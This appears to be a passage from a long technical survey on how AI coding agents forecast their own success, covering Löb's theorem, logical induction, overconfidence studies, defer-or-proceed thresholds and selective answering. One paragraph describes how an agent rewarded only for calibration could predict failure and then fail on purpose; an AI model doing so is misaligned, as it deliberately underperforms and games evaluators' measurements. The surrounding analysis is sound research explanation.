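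Hájek also points out that a ban on such probabilities would spread to other beliefs. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he cannot assign a probability to going to Iraq, he cannot assign one to her worrying either. He would also have to drop these probabilities when he began to deliberate and restore them when he finished, even if he had learned nothing that justified either change.

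Levi could accept these consequences. He concedes that probabilities for one's own options need not be contradictory, but claims they are useless for deliberation because they cannot help an agent calculate which option is best. The dispute is partly about what "probability" means. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that such disagreements are often terminological, since the ban holds if a degree of belief is defined by betting behavior, following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, but a trivial extension of that definition removes it.

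Predicting an act still differs from deciding on it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer with a brain chip that lets scientists control the volunteer's thoughts. The scientists announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer can predict the walk from the evidence of this announcement, but a decision to walk would be based on reasons for walking.

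The dispute has limited bearing on the coding agent. Levi's argument does not apply to the agent's chance of success if it edits now, because the agent cannot simply choose that chance. Nor does it apply to choices the agent will face an hour from now, since the agent is not yet deliberating about them. But the betting example does point to a practical problem, because an agent that controls an outcome can make its forecast come true. If an evaluator rewarded only accurate forecasts, the agent could get perfect calibration and perfect Brier scores by predicting failure on every task and then failing on purpose, so the evaluator has to reward success as well.

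### Why an agent cannot prove its own reasoning sound

An agent might try to avoid uncertain forecasts by relying on proof. Suppose the coding agent uses a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of inference, and changes the payment code only when T proves that the change is safe. It will use T again tomorrow on code it hasn't seen yet. To approve tomorrow's changes in advance, it might try to prove today that whenever T proves a statement φ, φ is true.

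Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that a consistent formal system T cannot prove the general principle that whatever T proves is true. The theorem states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. A system that proved the principle for every φ would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and assume that T proves □φ → φ. It is possible to construct a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. In words, ψ means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". The argument then has three steps:

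1. T can show that if it proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ. It would prove □ψ too, because T can verify its own proofs. Putting these together, T proves □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. So T proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. T has now proved ψ.
3. Because T has proved ψ, it can also prove □ψ. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, it proves φ.

Researchers who study agents that modify themselves or build successors call this the Löbian obstacle. An agent can sometimes prove that a proof system weaker than its own is sound, but if it approved only successors with weaker systems, each generation could prove less than the last.

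The theorem applies to systems that can express basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. It does not show that the agent's reasoning is unsound, or prevent the agent from proving that a particular change is safe. The agent could have good evidence that T is reliable, such as a long record of proofs that others have checked. A proof in T that T is sound would not be reassuring, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own soundness.

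### Logical induction

The Löbian obstacle concerns certainty, so an agent might do better with probabilities. Ordinary probability theory is little help because it assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. An agent that had its own source code would then also know everything the code would output. A real agent may have its source code and still not know what it will do until the code runs.

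*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about computations and about its own probabilities, and improves them over time. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70 percent. A sequence of daily prices counts as a logical inductor if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem) can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. If the prices were wrong in some simple, lasting pattern, a trader could exploit it indefinitely, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their algorithm prevents this.

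One consequence is an introspection theorem. Suppose that on day n, where n is large enough, the algorithm gives a statement a probability clearly between 0.6 and 0.7. It will then also give a probability close to 1 to the statement "my probability for this on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7". If its probability for the first statement is clearly outside that range, it will give the second a probability close to 0. Here "clearly" means by more than a small margin of error around each boundary, and this margin shrinks over time.

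This margin lets the algorithm handle self-referential statements such as "my probability for this statement today is below 0.5". If the price were clearly below 0.5, the statement would be true and traders would buy shares in it. If the price were clearly above, they would sell, so over time it converges to 0.5. Whether the statement is true on a given day depends on a difference too small for any efficient trader to exploit. The reflective oracle answers its version of the paradox at random, while this algorithm is deterministic and only looks random to the traders.

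A second theorem concerns self-trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), another account of logical induction, contrasts it with self-trust in deductive logic. In rough form,

P_today(φ, given that P_later(φ) is above p) is at least about p.

If the algorithm conditions on giving φ a probability above 90 percent after more computation, its current conditional probability for φ is already at least about 90 percent. It defers to the later estimate because that estimate will be based on more computation.

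The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a test that changes gradually from no to yes just above p, because the theorem would fail with a sharp test. For example, let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ is below 0.5". If the later probability is above 0.5, φ is false, so today's probability for φ, conditional on that, should be 0. With a sharp test, the theorem would require it to be at least 0.5. The gradual test avoids this by giving little weight to later probabilities that are barely above the threshold.

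These theorems are consistent with Löb's theorem, because the algorithm never proves that its reasoning is sound. Their guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known bounds on how long that takes are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", since it uses its resources inefficiently and does not select what to reason about. The theorem on trusting a later self assumes that the later self still runs the same algorithm, so it gives no reason to trust an agent after someone has retrained it.

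Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm's probabilities become unbiased on a series of statements if it can find out whether each one was true before it has to predict the next. Without such feedback, its forecasts on an irregular series may be guesswork. The coding agent has no comparable guarantee, but if the engineer wants it to learn from its errors, it would be sensible for her to tell it whether each repair worked before she asks for its next forecast.

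## How well language-model agents predict their own success

When an engineer asks a coding agent how likely it is to succeed at a task, the agent's language model produces an estimate, and only experiments can show how accurate that estimate is. In nearly all experiments so far, agents have succeeded less often than they predicted.

### From "probability that I know" to "probability that I succeed"

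Research on such forecasts began with single questions. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). It is a model's estimate of whether it can answer a given question correctly, and the models of the time made this estimate better than chance. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extend the idea to agents with P(IS), the "probability that I succeed":

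P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t, given information I).

The information I might be only a description of the task, or it might include the code, a record of the work so far, or a finished repair. The forecaster can be a different agent from the one doing the work, as long as both use the same model.

Recalling the capital of France depends on what a model learned in training, but fixing a fault through a long series of edits, commands and tests also depends on what the agent finds along the way and on chance. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had agents attempt each of a set of command-line tasks 32 times. GLM-5.2, a large open model, predicted a 96 percent chance of success on one of these tasks and completed it in 29 attempts. The best forecast for another attempt would therefore be about 91 percent, and better self-knowledge would not make the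 outcome certain.

On another task, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times out of 32, and Qwen3.5-9B never did. The smaller model's prediction was useless as a forecast of its own performance, though it may have reflected how easy the task looked or how well a strong model would do.

### Before the work starts

The first experiment by Barkan and colleagues used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. A model read a task and replied with only a percentage, its estimated chance of solving the task in a single attempt. The researchers warned it in the prompt that it might have to solve the task later and that failing then would have very serious consequences. The model attempted the task in a separate conversation. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in models that have it, because those models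 could otherwise have solved the task before giving their forecast.

Every model was overconfident, despite the warning. Most still did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to make this distinction better, although most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed neither trend, so more capable models did not reliably make better forecasts. The overconfidence is a problem because, in a related experiment, the models' decisions to accept or decline tasks mostly followed their forecasts.

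The models could not reason before answering, so these results describe their first impressions of short tasks. The results also include no human comparison, and programmers might be just as optimistic. Barkan and colleagues mention a study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models judged their chances of success about as accurately as people did, or better.

Newer agents show the same optimism on longer tasks. Suvarna and colleagues gave three models only the description of each task and asked them to forecast their success before acting. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while the small models Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On the harder benchmark, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

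On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2's forecasts for individual tasks were no more accurate than using its average success rate as the forecast for every task. Its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. It succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts, so forecasting 73 percent for every task would have given a Brier score of at most 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20.

Overconfident forecasts can still help rank problems. On 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol greatly overestimated its ability to resolve them, but its confidence helped identify the more promising ones. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that mathematicians could use its confidence to decide which problems to spend time on, but not yet to judge which ones it is likely to resolve.

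### While the work goes on

Barkan and colleagues expected that an agent might forecast its success better once it had read the code and run some tests. In another experiment, they had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic work on 499 real software faults from SWE-Bench Verified, with a limit of 70 tool calls per fault. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of fixing the fault with the calls it had left. It gave a final estimate after submitting its repair. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that they were evaluating the accuracy of these estimates, not its success at the task.

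All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less so. Only four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off) distinguished successes from failures significantly better after submitting a repair than after their first tool call. Models that reason before answering did no better than the rest, which surprised the researchers.

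The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and later fell below its starting value. The models quickly became confident on tasks they would go on to complete, which distinguished those tasks from the failing ones, but their confidence on the failing tasks then gradually rose too. For example, if an agent's confidence after ten calls is 90 percent on the tasks it will complete and 60 percent on the rest, a threshold of 75 percent separates the two groups perfectly. If its confidence on the failing tasks has risen to 90 percent by the fiftieth call, no threshold can separate them.

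Part of this pattern may arise because, when an agent submitted a repair early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to all later steps. Late changes in AUROC therefore came only from tasks still under way, which were probably the harder ones. But rising confidence on those tasks is a practical problem, since they are the runs an engineer would most want to stop. Several Sonnet models were again much better at telling successes from failures when they looked back at a repair after submitting it.

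### Three models on 100 harder repairs

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a repair changes 107 lines in four files on average. Separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success but could not run tests. One read the task and the code before work began. Others read the record of the work when it was 25, 50 or 75 percent complete. Two more reviewed the finished repair, and one of them had to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

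The table gives each model's average forecast and its actual success rate, in percent.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Forecast before the work | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| At 25 percent of the work | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| At 50 percent | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| At 75 percent | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| After the work, bug-finding review | 61 | 62 | 47 |

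Among the forecasts made after the work, Gemini's had the largest gap, at 77 percent against an actual success rate of 22 percent. Its forecasts before the work averaged 99 percent, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Overconfidence on failed tasks was more common than underconfidence on successful ones. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the forecasts for failed tasks were 70 percent or higher, while 11 percent of the forecasts for successful tasks were below 30 percent.

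These agents did worse relative to a constant forecast than GLM-5.2 did. Using each model's actual success rate as the forecast for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, in the order of the table. The agents' own forecasts before starting work scored 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34.

Discrimination was weak at every stage. The next table gives AUROC, with the published 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses.

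| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| Ordinary review | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Bug-finding review | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The intervals are wide because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks. All but one include 0.5, so most of these forecasts may have been no better than chance at picking out the failures. Forecasts made before the work had a higher AUROC than ordinary reviews for all three models, even though the reviewers had more information. None of the individual differences is significant, and if there were no real effect, all three models would still differ in the same direction about one time in four. The data therefore don't show that seeing the repair made forecasts worse, but they show no clear benefit from it either.

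During the work, confidence fell in 71 percent of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97 percent of Opus 4.5's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The drop was not a useful warning of failure. For GPT-5.2-Codex it was about the same size in successful and failed runs, and for Opus 4.5 it was slightly larger in successful ones (46 points against 38). Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first checkpoint and the second.

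GPT-5.2-Codex became more pessimistic about all tasks without getting better at telling which ones it would complete. Its overconfidence fell from 32 points at the first checkpoint to 12 at the last, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both, where 0.5 is chance. An engineer who saw only these falling averages could wrongly conclude that it had learned something about the tasks.

The Sonnet models in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues became more confident as they worked, while the forecasts in the newer study became less confident. The newer study used harder tasks and different models, and its forecasts came from a separate agent that read the record of the work instead of from the agent doing it. A separate agent might give a repair a lower chance of success just because it is unfinished. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

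### Why more information did not reliably help

Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a reviewer reading a finished repair focuses on how reasonable it looks rather than on what makes the task hard. In a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent that forecast in advance estimated a 45 percent chance of success, because the repair depended on the exact name of an internal option that would be hard to know without an outside reference. The reviewer saw a coherent change and estimated 82 percent, but the repair failed. Opus 4.5's average forecasts also fit this explanation. They had fallen to 17 percent when the work was three quarters done, then jumped to 61 percent once there was a finished repair to read.

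If plausible-looking code misleads reviewers, asking them to look for bugs should help. Another failed repair was to Open Library, an online book catalog. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and estimated an 85 percent chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would leave the new field out of the results, and estimated 25 percent.

Bug-finding reviews reduced calibration error for all three models, for example from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, at roughly twice the cost. A statistical correction to the ordinary forecasts worked better, with a calibration error of 0.01. Any change that lowers an overconfident agent's forecasts will improve its calibration, even if it doesn't help tell failed repairs from successful ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 on failed ones, so the reviews gave an engineer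 no better idea of which repairs to reject. The other two models lowered their forecasts more for failed repairs than for successful ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Opus 4.5), but neither difference was significant.

Shared blind spots are another likely reason. An agent usually submits a repair when it finds nothing more to fix, so the remaining faults are mostly ones it failed to notice. A reviewer built on the same model will probably miss many of them too, and a different model may not do much better. Before the work began, all three models agreed on whether success was more likely than not for 87 percent of the tasks, but their shared forecast was correct for only 13 percent of those tasks.

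The kind of information a judge sees also matters. The reviewers in this study could read code but not run it. Suvarna and colleagues instead had models judge complete records of attempts, including error messages and test output. For each task in the easier benchmark, a model chose the most promising of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. GLM-5.2 chose a successful attempt for 65 percent of the tasks, compared with 42 percent for random choice and 85 percent for a perfect judge. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54 percent when judging its own attempts. Evidence from running the code probably helped, although the study did not test the same judges without it.

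### When confidence becomes informative

Early confidence may also predict success poorly because the agent later changes its plan. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied five open models that searched the web to answer difficult questions and rated their confidence at every step. The average AUROC of these ratings was about 0.60 halfway through a run, was still below 0.70 at 90 percent, and reached 0.85 only with the final answer.

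For one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent as it tried different search terms. It rose to 85 percent when the agent opened a page about the right man, and to 95 percent once it had confirmed the answer. The early ratings were about searches the agent soon abandoned, so they carried little information about the outcome.

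Agents often announced such changes of direction. On BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, they did so at least once in 87 percent of runs and averaged more than eight changes per run. Before an agent's last change, its confidence was almost unrelated to whether it succeeded. Over the next five steps, the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5. This supports Li and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it, because an agent also tends to have more evidence by the time it makes its last change.

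The pattern was different on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where agents changed direction less often. Halfway through, the predictions of the three models tested had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Commands that create files or edit code limit what an agent can do next, so its early steps may reveal more about how the run will end. If this is right, an engineer could take a warning halfway through a repair more seriously than one halfway through a web search.

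The models were still badly overconfident. Halfway through the web-search runs, their confidence averaged 77 percent, compared with a success rate of 31 percent. Their final confidence averaged 65 percent, which was better but far too high.

An AUROC measured partway through a run can be hard to interpret. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) points out that high confidence can go with success because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the run is close to its end. Hathidara recorded a small agent in three simulated environments, including an online shop. The agent's stated confidence was barely related to success, but a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC of about 0.8 or higher in all three. An agent whose confidence simply fell with every step could therefore get a high AUROC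 without assessing its progress.

To remove these effects, Hathidara compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. An engineer needs this comparison to decide whether to abandon a run and start the same repair again. It is also a harder test. Even after training to forecast its success, the agent was better at recognizing which tasks it would fail than which attempts at a task would succeed. Most of the other studies compare different tasks, so their AUROC values are weak evidence of how well an agent can distinguish between attempts at the same task.

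Agents may also have information about their progress that their stated confidence leaves out. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from the internal activations of three small models as they worked on command-line, database and Python tasks. These predictions were more accurate than predictions from the models' output alone.

### Tasks that combine several skills

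An agent can estimate each of its skills accurately and still combine the estimates badly, as in the earlier example of a five-step repair. Suppose the payment repair requires the agent both to understand the shop's database and to write a correct change, and its probabilities of success are 0.8 and 0.7. If the two are independent, the probability that it does both is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. An agent that reported the average, 0.75, would be overconfident by 19 percentage points, and one that reported only the lower probability, 0.7, would be overconfident by 14.

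Skills are often not independent, so the product is only a rough estimate. The true chance of success could be as low as 0.5, if the agent never fails at both parts together, or as high as 0.7, if it fails at the database only when it also gets the change wrong. A good forecast therefore requires some knowledge of how often the agent's failures occur together.

In MIRROR's third experiment, a model rates, in a fresh conversation, its confidence from 0 to 100 that it will correctly answer a task combining two named subjects, such as arithmetic and facts. Wang scores these forecasts with the Compositional Calibration Error (CCE), which is the average of |p_ab − A_ab| − |p_a − A_a| over the tasks.

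The first version tested 15 models on about 25 tasks, and the CCE ranged from 0.500 to 0.943. An expanded version tested 16 models on 112 tasks, which covered every pair of MIRROR's eight subjects, and the CCE ranged from 0.434 to 0.758. Wang concludes that models universally fail to predict their performance on combined tasks. Mistral Large's error fell from 0.943, the highest in the first version, to 0.642 in the expanded one, so the first version was probably too small to compare individual models.

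The formula makes these numbers hard to interpret. It leaves open whether the actual accuracy on a task, A_ab, is an average over several attempts or simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model forecasts 0.56 for every combined task and gets 56 percent of them right, so its calibration is perfect. If A_ab is an average of 0.56, its error is zero. If A_ab is 0 or 1, the error is 0.44 on each task it gets right and 0.56 on each one it gets wrong, and the average is

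0.56 × 0.44 + 0.44 × 0.56 ≈ 0.49.

This perfectly calibrated model has a CCE of 0.49 if its error on the main subject is zero. In the expanded version, Wang gives individual scores for twelve models, and six scored 0.49 or lower. The models answered at a setting that removes most randomness, so there was little reason to repeat a task, and the 0-or-1 reading seems more likely. On that reading, a CCE of about 0.5 is not by itself evidence of failure.

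It is also unclear how Wang obtained p_a, the forecast for the main subject. The models gave direct percentages for combined tasks, but MIRROR's standard calibration scores for single subjects use bets. If p_a came from bets, part of the CCE could reflect the switch from bets to percentages.

The formula also leaves out the second subject and does not compare the combined forecast with the product of the two separate forecasts. A model could have a high CCE because it overrates its ability in the second subject, even if it combines its two estimates perfectly. To test the combining step directly, a researcher could ask the model for p_a, p_b and p_ab, and check whether p_ab is close to p_a × p_b on tasks where the skills are roughly independent.

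A simpler result from the expanded version is more convincing. On combined tasks, every model's average confidence was above 73 percent and its accuracy was below 54 percent. The models were clearly overconfident, but models are overconfident about single tasks too, so this result does not show that combining skills made their forecasts worse.

### Asking about effort instead of confidence

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether other self-ratings predict a model's errors better than its stated confidence does. They drew on a psychological theory of how people appraise situations. Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, science and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10. It also rated pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to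 its goals. The researchers tested only whether these ratings predicted errors and took no position on what produced the ratings.

Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted errors at least as well as confidence did, and a high effort rating meant a mistake was more likely. The best single rating for each model had an AUROC about 7 to 10 points higher, on average, than that of confidence. This overstates the gain, because confidence is one of the seven ratings, so the best of them can never do worse. But effort was the best rating so often, and added so much to predictions based on confidence, that the advantage is probably real. Pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance added little.

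Effort ratings were most useful on tasks that required reasoning. On tasks that mainly required recalling facts, confidence and ability were more often the best predictors, perhaps because recalling a wrong fact takes no more effort than recalling a right one. Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings reflect the model as well as the task.

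Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort ratings were better calibrated than confidence. This result is weaker because researchers must first convert an effort rating, such as 3 out of 10, into a probability, and its calibration depends on how they do so.

None of the 38 tasks involved long work with tools, so the study doesn't show that asking about effort would help a coding agent predict whether its repair will succeed. An agent's effort can be roughly measured by the number of tokens it reads and writes. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), leading models tried to predict this number before starting coding tasks. Their predictions were inaccurate, but might be good enough to warn a user that a run will be expensive.

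Most of the ratings in *Beyond Confidence* came after the answer, but in a further test six models had to consider their effort, ability or confidence before answering hard questions, and could then decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28 percent of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it was right on 35 percent of the questions it answered after considering its confidence, 39 percent after considering effort, and 42 percent after considering all three. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mini, considering effort or confidence gave almost the same result, and Llama 3.3 made worse choices about which questions to answer after considering effort than after considering confidence. Gemini 3 Flash's advance ratings were informative, but it made little use of them when deciding whether to answer.

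## When an agent should proceed, ask or stop

Suppose the coding agent has drafted a repair to the payment code and estimates that it will work with probability p. It can install the repair or hand the job back to the engineer. Let B be the gain if the repair works, C the loss if it fails, and k the cost of handing the job back, such as the engineer's time. On average, installing the repair is worth pB − (1 − p)C, and handing the job back is worth −k. Installing is therefore the better choice when

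pB − (1 − p)C > −k, or equivalently p > (C − k)/(B + C).

If a working repair scores 1, a faulty one scores −9 and deferring scores −0.5, the threshold for proceeding is 8.5/10 = 0.85. An agent that gives its repair an 80 percent chance of working should then hand the job back, even though the repair would probably work. If a faulty repair scored −1 instead, the threshold would be 0.25, and a 40 percent chance would be enough to proceed.

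*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces such rules to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. In Chow's version, the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and λ for declining, so the classifier should answer when its chance of being right is at least 1 − λ. The formula above gives the same result with B = 0, C = 1 and k = λ. The formula also shows why a test that counts only right answers encourages guessing, a problem that *UtilityBench* (2026) mentions. On such a test, C and k are both 0, so the threshold is 0.

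The rule works only if p is roughly right. With B = C = 1 and k = 0, the threshold is 0.5. If an agent's true chance of success is 0.35 but it estimates 0.73, it will go ahead and lose 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 on average, whereas it would lose nothing by deferring. (In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, 0.35 was GPT-5.2-Codex's average success rate and 0.73 was its average forecast for finished repairs.) Overconfidence does harm here only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. With C = 9 and k = 0.5, an agent that estimated 0.73 would still defer, but an agent that estimated 0.9 when its true chance was 0.5 would go ahead and lose 4 on average.

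The value of deferring also depends on who takes over. If the engineer would complete the repair with probability q, handing it to her is worth qB − (1 − q)C − k, and the agent should do the work itself only when p > q − k/(B + C). With q = 0.95 and the same high stakes, the threshold rises from 0.85 to 0.90. With q = 0.6 it falls to 0.55, but at that threshold trying would lose about 3.5 on average whoever did the work, so it would be better to leave the code alone. Researchers call this problem "learning to defer". Lin and colleagues explain that the best policy defers when the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking is lower than the model's own expected loss. These are not necessarily the cases where the model is least certain.

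### When to think or check first

The agent could also test the repair before deciding. Russell and Wefald, whose *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) is a standard reference on the subject, proposed choosing such steps by their value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines this as the expected improvement in the decision, minus the cost of the computation. For a single step,

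value = expected worth of the best action afterward − worth of the best action now − cost of the step.

The agent should stop deliberating and act when no step has a positive value. The same calculation covers looking something up, which brings in outside information, and thinking for longer, which *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) treats as producing internal information. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the calculation to the reasoning a language model writes before it answers.

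When B = 1, C = 9, k = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the agent's best choice without a test is to hand the job back, which is worth −0.5. With a perfect test, it would install the repair 80 percent of the time and hand the job back otherwise, which is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. The test therefore adds 1.2, so it is worth running if the burden of running it is less than that. If p were 0.99, the same test would add only 0.085, because it would rarely change the decision.

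Now suppose p is 0.7 and the test passes every good repair but catches only half of the faulty ones. A pass raises the agent's estimate to 0.7/0.85, or about 0.82. This is below the threshold of 0.85, so the agent would hand the job back whatever the result, and the test on its own is worth nothing. But if the agent can run a second, independent test of the same kind, two passes raise the estimate to about 0.90, so the agent can go ahead. Together the tests are worth about 0.41, not counting what it takes to run them.

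An agent that considers only the next step would miss this. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) show that this "myopic" rule tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change the agent's mind. They also prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility each computation uses up. In the last example, perfect information is worth 1.05, so if each check uses up 0.1, the best policy makes at most 10.5 checks on average.

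Working out the value of a check also takes effort, and the agent could ask whether that effort is worthwhile, and so on without end, which is known as the regress problem. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that deciding how to deliberate is often harder than the original task.

Choosing which tests to run before acting can quickly become difficult. In an example from Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, a robot can dig at one of three sites, for gold, silver or copper, or not dig at all. It has five hours for tests, which take two, three and two hours respectively. With the paper's probabilities and payoffs, it should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, the only metal worth more. Otherwise, it should test for copper. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing the first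 test is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This holds even when the robot can test each site only once and each test has only two possible results.

Russell and Subramanian propose optimizing the agent's program instead of each decision. They call an agent "bounded-optimal" if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine and in the same environment. A developer could test several simple policies, such as "run the tests once, then ask if the estimate is below 85 percent", on many past repairs and install the best one. The developer does the demanding calculation once, in advance, and the agent only follows the policy. However, a fixed policy will sometimes fit the situation badly. Zhang, Cui and colleagues describe fixed thresholds for tool use as simple but brittle.

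### Selective answering and its price

A system that answers questions can apply the threshold rule by answering only when its confidence is high enough. Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines them for a threshold τ:

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − τ).

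Utility is positive only if the share of answers that are right exceeds τ. However, it can be positive even when the system should have withheld some of its answers. Suppose τ is 0.75 and a system answers every question, getting 95 percent right in one half and 60 percent in the other. Its utility is 0.775 − 0.75 = 0.025. If it answered only the first half, its utility would be 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.10.

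A single score also requires choosing how much an abstention is worth relative to a right and a wrong answer. For this reason, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) keeps coverage and risk separate and compares methods by their risk at equal coverage. If coverage differed, a method could look more reliable just because it answers fewer questions.

A system that answers selectively withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues mentioned earlier, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent at an AUROC of 0.71 meant withholding 52 percent of the right answers. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so the loss came from poor discrimination.

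Their error rate is a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. In this example, the system still answers 36 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent incorrectly, so about one in eight answers a user sees is wrong. The last two columns of the table use the same calculation.

| AUROC | Right answers withheld | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
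| 0.71 | 52% | 41% | 12% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 59% | 8% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% | over 76% | under 7% |

The exact number of right answers lost to reduce errors depends on the shape of the simulated distributions, and it can differ between two confidence signals with the same AUROC. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole trade-off between right answers kept and errors made.

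Better confidence signals can also let real models answer more questions at the same error rate, though not on every task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small models check their own answers and used the result as a confidence score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters could answer 46 percent of the questions with a 10 percent error rate. It could answer only 1 percent at that error rate when the signal was the average log-probability of its answer. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-checking reduced the error rate at 80 percent coverage only from 44 to 40 percent, while using the total log-probability of the answer gave 38 percent.

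### Expressing uncertainty instead

Yona and colleagues argue that models can keep many of the correct answers they would lose by abstaining if they answer and state how sure they are. If a calibrated model is 60 percent sure of each answer in a group, about 60 percent of those answers are right, and abstaining discards them. If the model hedges instead, the reader gets those correct answers and knows that any given answer could be wrong.

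The hedge has to match the model's own state, which they call faithful uncertainty. They measure a model's intrinsic confidence in a claim by asking the same question repeatedly:

intrinsic confidence = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict the claim.

They then estimate how likely a reader would think the claim is from its wording alone. A response's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between this estimate and the model's intrinsic confidence. Suppose the coding agent blames a certain function for the double charges, and 4 out of 10 fresh attempts contradict this, so its intrinsic confidence is 0.6. If it writes "the fault is in this function" and a reader takes that as 95 percent certain, the response's faithfulness is 0.65. "The fault is probably here, but I have other suspects" would score higher. On a version of this measure that gives every confidence level equal weight,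 current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means their wording is unrelated to their confidence.

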